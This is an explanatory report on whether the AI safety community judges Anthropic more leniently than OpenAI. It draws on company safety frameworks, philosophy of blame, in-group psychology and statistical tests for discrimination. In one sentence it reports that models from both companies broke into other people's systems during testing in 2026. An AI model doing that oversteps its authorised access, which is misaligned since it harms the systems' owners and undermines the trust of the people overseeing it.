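# Does the AI safety community judge Anthropic and OpenAI by different standards?

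## Who are the two companies, and who judges them?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American AI companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic makes Claude. Both say that AI could do great harm and that they want to develop it responsibly. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, writers, campaigners, evaluators and donors concerned mainly with severe harm from advanced AI, such as systems escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Its members criticise both companies, and some complain that their colleagues go easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI. This complaint has come up many times on the community's forums.

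### The split

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help scale its research and products, according to its page *Our structure*. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. At the end of 2020 he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues decided to leave, and in 2021 they started Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* says Anthropic had seven founders, all former OpenAI employees.

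These people had done much to start the race they now worried about. Anthropic writes in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that members of its founding team worked out "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model before ChatGPT.

Accounts of why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI differ somewhat. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that Amodei wanted to build a model people could trust more. A later Fortune profile adds that the founders thought OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* gives a timeline that is less flattering to everyone. It starts with early differences with OpenAI co-founder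 Greg Brockman over caution and growth, followed by a loss of trust in the leadership and then a fight over who controlled the language-model projects and who got the credit. Safety and status could both have been motives, but people remember the safety story. Anthropic's admirers take it as a reason to trust the company, while its critics treat it as a promise the company should be held to.

Anthropic intended to sell something from the start. When it announced its first $124 million in funding, it said its goal was research towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which it would then deploy in ways that benefit people (Anthropic, 2021). It expected to focus on research "in the immediate term".

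### What each company says it is for

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it also promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. The promise would typically apply if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had left this promise out of its new principles. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) restated the mission alongside five principles and acknowledged that AI will bring new risks, which it listed under the heading of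 resilience.

The wording of OpenAI's mission has itself caused disagreement. In its tax filing for 2022, OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* documents that the filing OpenAI submitted in late 2025 omitted both "safely" and the part about financial return. The article, which also ran as The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026), concludes that the company now ranks profit above the safety of its products, but grants that OpenAI's website still names safety when it discusses the mission. However, the new wording is nearly the same as the mission sentence in OpenAI's Charter, which never included "safely". The Charter addresses safety in the sentences that follow.

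Anthropic's legal purpose has changed too, though less. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) found that in its 2021 incorporation papers, the company undertook to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replace that phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity". Neither wording includes "safely". But the company puts safety first in its public descriptions of itself. Anthropic (2026) gives its mission as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier" on the page announcing in October that it had filed to sell shares to the public.

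In the 2023 essay, Anthropic said it builds AI despite worrying about it because useful safety research needs the largest models. It argued that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods don't work on small models, and that nobody can tell how a method will behave at scale without trying it there. It added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need one to prove it. Anthropic conceded that this research may hasten the technology it is supposed to make safe, and called the trade-off a balancing act. Much of the later argument about the company is about whether to accept this reasoning. People who do will see each new Claude model as partly necessary for safety work, while those who don't will see Anthropic as another competitor in a race, using safety as an excuse.

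The two companies now look more alike in legal form than they once did. Both are public benefit corporations, a status for companies that pledge to balance the interests of shareholders with the public good. Experts told the Associated Press in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the mechanisms Anthropic describes leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure that good. OpenAI's original nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, and a Foundation committee oversees safety and security.

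### Safety frameworks, system cards and pauses

Missions are too vague to break. Critics get more purchase on the companies' written policies.

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic said it planned to make commitments, which outsiders could check, to develop models past a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. That September it published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research institute GovAI, counts eleven companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's.

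The RSP ties safeguards to what a model can do. For example, one capability threshold is the ability to help someone with modest resources and training make a biological weapon. Once a model reaches it, Anthropic has to apply stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers (programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material), limits on who gets access, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic first switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

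It is harder to tell whether a model has crossed the line than the scheme suggests. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing didn't show that the risk was high, either. The company supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. So Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. Many disputes are therefore about judgement calls made under uncertainty, which are much harder for outsiders to condemn than a clear breach of a rule.

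A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or deploying models if they reach the threshold before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic had described the RSP as a public commitment of this sort, but dropped the promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Williams and Freund point out that the promise already had an exception. A competitor clause in a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones.

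Two kinds of report let outsiders see whether a company keeps to its framework. Both companies publish system cards, which describe the tests the developer ran on a particular model and the safeguards it put in place. Anthropic also introduced a broader Risk Report with version 3.0 of its framework, and promised one every three to six months. It assesses the overall risk from the company's models, including some used only internally, and explains why the company decided to carry on. Williams and Freund note that these are still largely self-reports, because Anthropic sets its own goals and decides what to black out.

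### Who does the judging

Much of the argument takes place on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was early to write about AI risk and is very pessimistic about it. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Anyone can post on either site, and readers vote posts and comments up or down. Employees of the AI companies also write there, so a critic of Anthropic may well get a reply from one of its employees.

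Independent commentators have audiences of their own. The most prolific is probably Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long, close readings of nearly everything the companies publish. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the prospectus that the company must file before it sells shares to the American public. He complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

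The Midas Project, a small nonprofit watchdog, checks AI companies against their own promises and publicises the gaps. Encode, an advocacy group that began as a youth organisation, campaigns for AI laws. Evaluators such as METR, another nonprofit, test models for dangerous abilities and review the companies' safety claims. They see things that forum writers can't, but they depend on the companies for access, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Funders' grants pay for a large share of the field, and some funders have also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part.

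People in these groups disagree, often sharply and not always along predictable lines. Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about version 3.0 of the RSP, mostly because it dropped the pause commitment. They became more positive as they read further, deciding that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, commenters argued over whether the commitment had ever been unconditional. One said the old text clearly presented it as unconditional, which would make the change massive.

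People are just as divided over whether Anthropic does more good than harm. Some think it is modestly more careful than its rivals and would rather see it in front than anyone else. Others think it may do more damage than OpenAI because it attracts safety-minded people who would otherwise oppose the whole enterprise. This disagreement reflects an older dispute between those who want to make AI safer from inside the companies and those who want to stop the companies. The community therefore has no single verdict to call lenient or harsh, so one has to ask who reacted and to what.

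### The charge and its opposite

Some EA Forum users have asked of Anthropic, "why do they get a pass?" They argue that it speeds up frontier AI development and openly aims to build AGI, and that almost everyone on the forum would agree it could contribute to a catastrophe. Some suspect that jobs and funding are part of the reason Anthropic gets a pass.

A more developed version of the argument starts in 2021, when Anthropic's founders said they would put safety first and the safety community supported them on that understanding. On this view, the community ought to keep checking whether the founders have kept their word, and it mostly hasn't. People who make this argument can accept that Anthropic has released its models less recklessly than OpenAI, but they answer that the releases were still reckless. This complaint can differ from the first, because it holds Anthropic to an absolute standard.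 Someone could accept it and think the community is equally soft on every AI company.

A summary on the EA Forum page *What could be more topical on the EAF* makes the related case that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. According to the summary, Anthropic later released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier, and it didn't clearly acknowledge that its policy had changed. The summary recommends that employees and prospective employees treat Anthropic more like a normal company racing on capabilities than like a safety organisation with a mission.

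The opposite view is rarer in print, and milder. In an undated note, the blogger awestover says it was a mistake to have been "too critical of Anthropic specifically", partly because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety teams and a better safety culture, and spend real money to show that they care. Westover also recalls that Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI causes something like human extinction at around 25 percent, yet builds it anyway, which looks incoherent. Westover argues that a person who holds true beliefs and acts inconsistently with them is still better placed than one with false beliefs, because actions can catch up over time. If critics punish the first person for the inconsistency, the easiest way to escape the criticism is to stop believing in the danger, or at least to stop talking about it. Westover is describing only their own past criticism, and doesn't claim that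 the community as a whole has been unfair to Anthropic.

Critics can compare the two companies on many similar actions. Each has weakened its safety framework and been accused of rushing out models before the promised safeguards or reports were ready. In 2026 both disclosed that their models had broken into other people's systems during testing. Both lobby on AI laws and have used contracts that restricted what departing staff could say.

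## What would show a double standard?

OpenAI could draw more criticism than Anthropic every year without a double standard, because it might have done worse things. Distinguishing a double standard from a difference in conduct requires a definition strict enough to rule some cases out, and philosophers who write about blame have worked out most of one.

### Unequal blame

Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, describe a hypocrite as someone who is disposed to blame others, but not herself, for breaking a rule, and who has no good reason for the difference. They think favouritism involves the same kind of unfairness, even when the person isn't making an exception for herself. In one example, Olivia, who is enamoured of Paige, blames herself and everyone else except Paige for lying. In another, a mother scolds only one of two equally guilty sons.

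Fritz and Miller define the fault as a disposition, so a single episode can't show whether someone has it. They contrast Olivia with a man whose blame varies with his mood and whatever else is on his mind. He is inconsistent, but he doesn't favour anybody. A forum writer who attacked OpenAI one month and was too busy to write about Anthropic the next may likewise be inconsistent without favouring either company.

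They add in a footnote that the good reason has to be the one the critic is responding to. Even if Anthropic has behaved better than OpenAI and deserves gentler treatment, a critic who goes easy on it because her friends work there is still biased. So evidence that Anthropic has the better record wouldn't clear its admirers of favouritism, nor would their favouritism show that its record is bad.

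Telech and Tierney (2019) give the most exact statement of the rule in *The Comparative Nonarbitrariness Norm of Blame*. They imagine a parent whose two adult children together steal $10,000 from her. She gives both a stern talking-to but tells only one of them to pay back $5,000. Either response would have been a fair one to the theft, but the parent goes wrong by treating the two children differently. They argue that a person blames arbitrarily if she blames one wrongdoer significantly more than another for the same action and no morally relevant difference explains it. The difference could lie in how each wrongdoer relates to the action or in the critic's position towards each of them.

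A critic can be right about both companies and still be unfair. If a critic gave OpenAI the harshest criticism it could deserve, showing that the same critic gave Anthropic roughly the criticism it deserved does not refute the charge of a double standard.

Telech and Tierney also apply their rule only to judgments made by the same person. Two unrelated parents may respond differently to identical thefts, because each can choose from a range of fair responses. By the same reasoning, if one LessWrong writer attacks OpenAI and a different one excuses Anthropic, neither has broken the rule. This makes it awkward to say that the safety community has a double standard. Even if every member were consistent, the community could put far more pressure on OpenAI if ten members followed that company and only two followed Anthropic. OpenAI might reasonably resent that, but its complaint would be about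 uneven scrutiny rather than a double standard.

In *A Modest Defense of Somewhat Selective Outrage*, Piovarchy and Siskind (2025) say that people accuse someone of selective outrage when that person is much angrier about one wrong than about another that looks relevantly similar, and seems to have no reasonable justification for the difference. The accusers usually question the person's motives, because they suspect that someone who really cared about the norm would have minded both wrongs. The paper covers groups as well as individuals, and violations of different but similar norms as well as repeated violations of the same one. Siskind, better known as the blogger Scott Alexander, is himself widely read in the safety community.

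This report defines a double standard as judging relevantly similar acts differently because of who did them, so different treatment alone isn't enough. The requirement that the acts be similar comes from the philosophers, and this definition makes the cause explicit.

Philosophers disagree about whether unfair critics lose the right to blame. Fritz and Miller hold that a critic who is disposed to blame some people but not others for the same kind of wrong has no right to blame anyone for it until that disposition goes. The philosopher Patrick Todd finds this absurd. Many Americans blamed the terrorists who attacked Paris and Orlando but hardly noticed attacks in Turkey, and Todd doesn't believe a terrorist could silence them by pointing this out. In their reply, *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame* (2019), Fritz and Miller say that critics lose the right only if they regard some people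 as mattering less, not if they are merely tired, distracted or unaware. Vogt has since defended the view that hypocrites lose their standing to blame by denying moral equality. Whichever view is correct, someone who is soft on Anthropic can still be right that OpenAI broke a promise.

### Which differences may change a verdict?

Hardly any two acts match exactly, so a charge of double standards depends on which differences justify different judgments. Severity is one, since skipping a safety test is worse than publishing its results two weeks late. Another is how much harm could have followed, which depends on what the model could do at the time. The same lapse is more serious with a 2026 model than with a 2023 one, so a critic who has grown angrier over the years may just be responding to more capable models.

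Promises make the comparison harder. If two companies each launch a model without a report, and only one had promised a report, it is fair to blame that company more because it also broke its promise. But a critic who objects only to broken promises rewards companies for promising nothing. It makes sense to judge the missing report and the broken promise separately, then check whether the critic weighed each the same way for both companies.

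Critics can fairly judge a company less harshly for being candid, for example when it discloses its own mistake before a journalist does. They can also fairly consider its past conduct when facts are missing. If nobody knows whether a company hid a test result or forgot to publish it, its history of hiding or publishing results is relevant evidence. That history matters much less once the facts are clear, and a critic who adds old offences to each new one is punishing the company repeatedly for the same conduct.

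Telech and Tierney also allow for differences in the critic's position, so someone with decisive evidence against one wrongdoer and weak evidence against another may blame them unequally. This is reasonable, but it gives a company an advantage if its staff talk to its critics. *Situational dependence and blames arrow* (2024) argues that people are unreliable at noticing the circumstances that excuse others. A critic with friends at Anthropic will hear excuses such as a rival's surprise launch, an evaluator's illness or a compromise that prevented something worse. OpenAI may have had equally good excuses, and a critic who has never asked about them is judging honestly but on lopsided information.

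The philosophers' examples mostly suggest that being close to a company is a reason to judge it more strictly. Fritz and Miller note that a mother may owe her own sons a scolding that she doesn't owe to every guilty child in the neighbourhood. Piovarchy and Siskind think people can reasonably be angrier at their own government than at a foreign one, because they know more about it and have a better chance of changing it. Many people in the safety community encouraged, staffed or funded Anthropic in its early days. If that matters, it gives them a reason to watch Anthropic more closely.

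A relevant difference also has to be big enough to justify the difference in judgment. In 2013 many Americans were outraged when Syria's government killed people with chemical weapons, though it had already killed far more with conventional weapons. Piovarchy and Siskind accept that chemical weapons may be somewhat worse, but they don't think this could account for the whole difference in outrage, especially given the numbers of dead. Similarly, if Anthropic explained a bad decision more fully than OpenAI explained the same decision, that might justify criticizing Anthropic more mildly, but it wouldn't justify staying silent about the decision.

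Yet Piovarchy and Siskind also partly defend the people who were outraged by the chemical weapons. They describe a game in which players can pay into a common pot, which grows and is then shared among everyone, or keep their money and still take a share. Many people will pay in as long as enough others do, so a few cheats can set off a cascade in which each person who stops paying leads another to stop. Punishment prevents this only if it is credible, and a community has limited time and energy for punishing, so it may do best to defend rules that are already well established and easy to recognise. Outsiders can usually tell whether a government used gas, even though they can seldom tell whether it had a legitimate reason for killing civilians.

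Critics of AI companies have limited time and energy, so they might sensibly concentrate on breaches of plain written promises and neglect less clear-cut misconduct that was just as bad. If OpenAI's breaches were plainer, OpenAI would draw more criticism even if critics favoured neither company. We can test this explanation by checking whether critics are equally hard on Anthropic whenever it breaks a plain promise.

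### How much, how harshly, how soon, and to what end

People who argue about leniency often mean different things by it. One person may complain that nobody wrote about an Anthropic scandal, and another that the criticism was too polite. A comparison can measure at least four things: how much critics said, how harsh they were, how soon they spoke, and what consequence they demanded.

The amount of criticism is the easiest thing to measure, but also the easiest to misread. A company with more users, more leaks and a more famous chief executive will prompt more posts about everything it does, good or bad. A long forum thread may also consist of ten people arguing about a definition.

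The harshness of criticism is closer to what the charge is about, but a reader has to grade it. Besides insults, the reader should look for signs of leniency, such as treating an act as a puzzling exception, assuming good intentions, or surrounding a serious complaint with praise. Some writers are polite to everyone, so it makes sense to compare each critic's tone about Anthropic with their tone about OpenAI.

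Speed should be counted from the day on which critics could have known. If OpenAI's conduct came out in a leak and Anthropic put its own on page 90 of a system card, a slower reaction to Anthropic might only show how long it takes to read 90 pages. (It might also show that Anthropic knew where to put things.)

Critics can describe both companies' conduct in the same words and still demand different consequences. They may ask a company for an explanation, a correction or a resignation, or they may ask its staff to quit, its customers to leave or a regulator to step in. Suppose 200 posts mildly regret something OpenAI did, while 20 posts harshly criticize Anthropic for something similar and tell its employees to resign. A single score combining the amount and severity of criticism would hide the fact that OpenAI received more criticism but Anthropic's was harsher.

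### Four explanations and what they predict

If critics do react differently to the two companies, there are four main explanations, and more than one can be true. The leniency explanation is that critics favour Anthropic and so criticise it less than its actions deserve. The record explanation is that the companies have behaved differently. Even people who make the leniency charge sometimes suspect this. The EA Forum post *opinionated take on ea and ai safety* asks why Anthropic gets a pass, and also whether effective altruists think its AGI is less likely to kill everyone than other companies' AGI.

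The higher-bar explanation is that critics are harder on Anthropic because it claims to be the safer company. The complaint about Dario Amodei's inconsistency that awestover later regretted is an example, because a chief executive who had never admitted the danger would not have faced it. The attention explanation is that people notice one company more because it is larger, better known or more often the subject of leaks.

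| Explanation | When the same critic judges two similar acts | When readers judge real acts with the company's name hidden | Where the effect should be strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Milder on Anthropic | The gap shrinks or goes | Unclear cases, and critics close to Anthropic |
| Record | Equal, once the acts really match | The gap stays, since OpenAI's acts are worse | Unclear cases, where past conduct fills in missing facts |
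| Higher bar | Harsher on Anthropic | Anthropic's acts look less bad | Broken promises and claims to be safer |
| Attention | Equal in tone, with more and earlier comment on the better-known company | Tone doesn't change | Amount and speed |

If critics are lenient towards Anthropic, they will treat it more mildly overall, and the gap will be widest when the facts are unclear. The same would be true if they were responding to a better record. A critic who says "I trust them on this one" could be showing favouritism or drawing a reasonable inference from experience. Clear cases are more informative, because a good record gives less reason to excuse an undisputed breach.

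People would post less about Anthropic if they were lenient toward it, but also if they paid it less attention, at least while it was the smaller company. Looking only at people who did comment, and at how harsh they were, can help separate these explanations. Timing can help too, but not always. Criticism of Anthropic might have grown in 2026 because it dropped its pause commitment, which would fit the explanation that critics respond to a company's record, or because its preparations to sell shares to the public drew more attention.

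Critics could be lenient toward Anthropic on some issues and hold it to a higher standard on others, so that the two biases cancel out on average. For example, they might excuse its hurried releases more readily than OpenAI's but judge its broken promises more harshly. Equal treatment on average is therefore weak evidence that critics are unbiased.

Unequal attention can also reflect a double standard. Fritz and Miller suggest that Americans may have blamed the attackers in Turkey less because Western news media covered those attacks in less depth. Piovarchy and Siskind answer that the causation often runs the other way, with editors giving some victims less space because they know their audience cares less about them. On a forum, readers' votes help decide which posts get attention. If posts attacking OpenAI get more upvotes than equally good posts attacking Anthropic, writers will learn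 to write more attacks on OpenAI, and the readers' preference will look like a difference in coverage.

### How people judge their own side

Whether favouritism is likely here depends partly on how people generally treat offenders from their own group. Psychologists have found evidence of both leniency and severity.

The leniency is clearest towards leaders. *A Double Standard when Group Members Behave Badly* reports a series of studies, with 623 participants, on how people judged leaders and ordinary members who unexpectedly broke the rules. Several of the experiments used captains and players in football or netball competitions. The studies tested the hypothesis that people forgive serious offences by their own group's leaders but not by its ordinary members or the leaders of other groups, which psychologists call "transgression credit". In *Bribery, Blackmail, and the Double Standard for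 Leader Transgression*, Randsley de Moura found the same pattern with graver offences. Participants judged their own group's leaders less punitively than they judged anyone else, regardless of how severe the offence was or whether it had served the group.

Abrams, Travaglino and colleagues (2014) tested whether leaders lose this credit for certain offences, and report in *A step too far* that racism inhibits it. Their later paper, *Collective deviance* (2021), may be more relevant to companies because it studies whole groups rather than individual offenders. It reports what they call a "Deviant Ingroup Protection effect".

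How strongly people identify with a group also seems to matter. *Effects of Ingroup Identification on Ingroup Favouritism during Fairness Norm Enforcement* looked at reactions to unfair offers for dividing a sum. People who identified strongly with their group were more willing than others to accept a moderately unfair split, such as seven to three, from a fellow member. Their good opinion of the group apparently outweighed any added disappointment from having expected better of it.

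In the opposite tendency, called the black sheep effect, people judge an offender from their own side more harshly than a similar offender from outside. *The black sheep effect*, a paper about how people judge misbehaving robots, reviews earlier experiments on humans. In one, participants rated a team-mate who defected to a rival much more negatively than they rated a defector from another team. In another, people punished members of their own group more than outsiders for unfair bargaining. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* says that most of the relevant studies found people both praised and condemned their own side more strongly than outsiders, but that these studies drew on a narrow range of people, mainly students in the United States, Japan and Germany.

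*Exemplary Self-Discipline, Leniency towards Others* found that people were less inclined to rebuild trust with offenders from their own group than with offenders from outside it. It points to a theory that may explain the effect, in which the offender has disappointed higher expectations and the group wants to protect its norms. This theory closely resembles the higher-bar explanation.

However, the effect doesn't appear on every measure. In *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants*, Rullo, Presaghi and Livi (2015) put 52 students into groups for a competitive game in which some players behaved aggressively. The students rated aggressors from their own group worse, but didn't show the same pattern when they retaliated. This is a reason to record criticism and punitive action separately for AI companies. In *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19*, Sinclair-Thompson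 and Hunter (2026) found in two studies that people judged members of their group who broke pandemic rules more harshly than members who kept them, but found no evidence that social identity affected this.

Psychology doesn't give a general answer. *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* describes the research on punishment as mixed. Bystanders often punish outsiders more harshly than members of their own group, but sometimes they do the reverse, for instance when they are highly certain of guilt.

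That last condition suggests that if the safety community does think of Anthropic as one of its own, critics might be gentle about its disputed judgement calls and severe about its undisputed breaches. How people see Anthropic also matters. Those who regard it as the safety movement's leading company would be inclined to give it the benefit of the doubt, while those who think it deserted the movement for commerce would treat it as a defector. Others don't regard it as one of their own at all. These studies can suggest what to test but can't predict the result, because judging football captains in a short experiment is very different from judging companies that specialists have followed for years.

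### A count that misleads

A test for a double standard can fail even if it counts how many acts by each company drew condemnation and adjusts for how bad the acts were. An invented example shows how this can happen.

Suppose critics condemned 14 of 20 acts by OpenAI (70 percent) and 10 of 20 by Anthropic (50 percent). This looks like leniency toward Anthropic until a researcher sorts the acts by severity. OpenAI committed 15 severe acts and 5 mild ones, while Anthropic committed 5 severe and 15 mild. Critics condemned 80 percent of the severe acts and 40 percent of the mild ones at each company, so the difference in the companies' records seems to explain the gap.

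Now suppose five of the Anthropic acts classified as mild, two of which critics had condemned, were actually severe. Reclassifying them gives Anthropic 10 severe acts, of which critics condemned 6, and 10 mild acts, of which they condemned 4.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, as first sorted | Anthropic, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe acts condemned | 12 of 15 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
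| Mild acts condemned | 2 of 5 (40%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| All acts condemned | 14 of 20 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Once the five sorting mistakes among the 40 acts are corrected, critics condemn 80 percent of OpenAI's severe acts and 60 percent of Anthropic's, a gap that the lenient sorting had hidden.

The mistakes are also the ones a biased community would make. Someone who favours Anthropic will condemn it less and will also be more inclined to rate its acts as mild. If the same people supply both the condemnation and the severity ratings, adjusting for severity removes part of the bias that the researcher is trying to find. Conversely, a rater who resented Anthropic might rate trivial acts as severe and so create a gap where none exists. The severity ratings need to come from someone else, ideally someone who doesn't know which company did what.

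A common way to test for discrimination, called a benchmark test, is to compare decisions about two groups after adjusting for relevant differences. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of comparing how often banks lend to Black and White applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and savings. The problem researchers discuss most is failing to adjust for a relevant difference. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) describes hypothetical police officers who search people for acting evasively. If evasive people are more likely to carry contraband, one group acts evasively more often, and researchers have no record of it, the officers will look prejudiced when they aren't. A count of AI scandals could likewise wrongly suggest a double standard if critics had seen one company mislead people in private and nobody had written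 it down.

### Better tests, and their weaknesses

Comparing a matched pair avoids some of this. A researcher finds two similar acts, one by each company, and compares how people received them, rather than adjusting for the differences among 40 assorted acts. Readers can then see how the two acts differ and decide how much each difference should count.

But someone has to pick the pairs, and a person who suspects leniency will remember the ones that show it. Piovarchy and Siskind relay an argument by a writer named Case that people who object to selective outrage are themselves selective about which cases they object to. The order of events can also matter. Piovarchy and Siskind list how usual an act seems among the influences on moral judgement. If OpenAI does something first and Anthropic does it a year later, people may judge Anthropic less harshly because they have become used to it.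 Including pairs in which Anthropic went first would correct for this.

Following the same critic across both companies fits the definition best, because it compares one person's verdicts. This removes differences between critics in temperament and general attitudes to AI. But it works only for people who comment on both companies, and they may be unusually conscientious. A critic who knows that readers are checking for bias may also even up the tone. The method also reveals little about people who stayed silent. Fritz and Miller mention a man who thinks a colleague deserves blame but can't bring himself to say so, because the colleague is so charming. They say he may still be disposed to blame the colleague, with the charm masking that disposition. Someone reading the public record would see only that he had criticised others and not this colleague.

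The name-swap test comes closest to isolating the effect of the company's name. An experimenter writes a description of an act, attributes it to OpenAI in half the copies and to Anthropic in the rest, and gives participants copies at random to judge. Any consistent difference in their judgments must come from the name. Researchers study hiring discrimination the same way, by sending employers identical applications under different names.

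Even so, the experiment wouldn't settle the argument alone. Safety researchers follow the news closely and would recognise most real events, so the experimenter would have to invent some. People may answer more fairly about an invented case than about a live one. Readers may also have a legitimate reason to respond differently to each name, since someone told that OpenAI "delayed a report" may fairly think of its earlier delays. The experimenter could reduce this problem by making the facts unambiguous and giving the same history of past conduct in every copy. Adding a fictional third company would also help show whether readers were lenient to Anthropic or just hard on OpenAI.

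Nobody appears to have published a name-swap test on these two companies, or a systematic count that compares what the same critics said about similar acts by each. Outside groups rate the companies, but a rating is itself a critic's judgment, so it can't show whether the critic was fair. The charge of leniency and the replies to it therefore rest on examples, impressions and inferences from people's motives.

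Another approach is to check whether the critics turned out to be right. The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test for discrimination, which compares how often decisions about different groups succeed. If police search a minority on weaker grounds than they search white people, they should find contraband on the minority less often. If banks lend to minority applicants only when they are exceptionally creditworthy, those borrowers should repay more often than others.

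Here, the test would compare the shares of accusations against Anthropic and OpenAI that later proved correct. Critics who were lenient towards Anthropic would accuse it only on strong evidence, so their accusations against it would prove correct more often than those against OpenAI.

The test can mislead even when critics treat everyone alike. Suppose critics accuse either company whenever they think there is at least a 50 percent chance that it broke a rule, and their estimates are accurate. They make ten accusations against each. For OpenAI, a breach was 90 percent likely in eight cases and 60 percent likely in two, so on average 8.4 of the accusations will prove correct. For Anthropic, a breach was 90 percent likely in two cases and 60 percent likely in eight, so on average 6.6 will prove correct. By the outcome test, critics would appear too quick to accuse Anthropic, although they applied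 the same 50 percent threshold to both companies.

Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Any bias affects borderline cases, but the test averages over all cases. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a "threshold test", which estimates the decision threshold and the spread of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) calls the threshold test a significant advance but says it takes considerable statistical knowledge to use properly. The test also needs data, and no statistical technique can make up for having perhaps only a few dozen comparable acts by the two AI companies.

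One can still use Becker's idea informally by checking whether critics turned out to be right when they gave a company the benefit of the doubt. If Anthropic's assurances failed about as often as OpenAI's and critics went on believing only Anthropic's, that would be hard to explain by its record. But the borderline problem remains, and many of the assurances concern disasters that haven't happened, so the outcome would look the same whether a company had been careful or just lucky.

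Direct evidence about motive would help where comparisons can't. Piovarchy and Siskind recommend not objecting to selective outrage unless there is good independent evidence that it comes from bad motives. Their advice is about when to object, so it doesn't rule out investigating a pattern without accusing anyone. But the same caution applies to conclusions, because unequal reactions can't by themselves show why a critic reacted that way. Piovarchy and Siskind also warn that complaints can backfire, because someone accused of criticising only one offender may respond by criticising neither.

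### Questions for every pair

Given these weaknesses, the best available evidence is a series of matched pairs, with the differences stated openly. The following questions apply to each:

- What did each company do, and would someone who didn't know their names call the acts equally severe?
- How much harm could have followed, given what the models could do at the time?
- What had each company promised in writing, and did it break the promise or first change it?
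- Who made the act public, and when could critics first have known about it?
- Did the same people comment on both acts, and what did each of them say about each?
- Do the amount of criticism, its harshness, its speed and the consequences demanded all point the same way?
- If critics gave a reason for treating the companies differently, is it true, is it big enough to explain the difference, and do they accept the same reason when it favours the other company?
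- Which of the four explanations would have predicted a different reaction?

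## Were weakened safety frameworks judged alike?

OpenAI loosened its safety framework in a single rewrite in April 2025. Anthropic loosened its RSP in several steps starting in October 2024. The largest by far came in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment. Most of these changes have no exact counterpart at the other company. The closest match is the competitor clause, which both companies adopted.

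### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into categories and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model with High capability would make an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely, while one with Critical capability could introduce an unprecedented kind. (Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.) OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

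The rewrite removed persuasion from the categories that OpenAI tracks. Until then, the company had assessed models before release for their ability to manipulate people, such as to swing an election. It now tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. It would instead restrict political uses of its products and investigate misuse after release.

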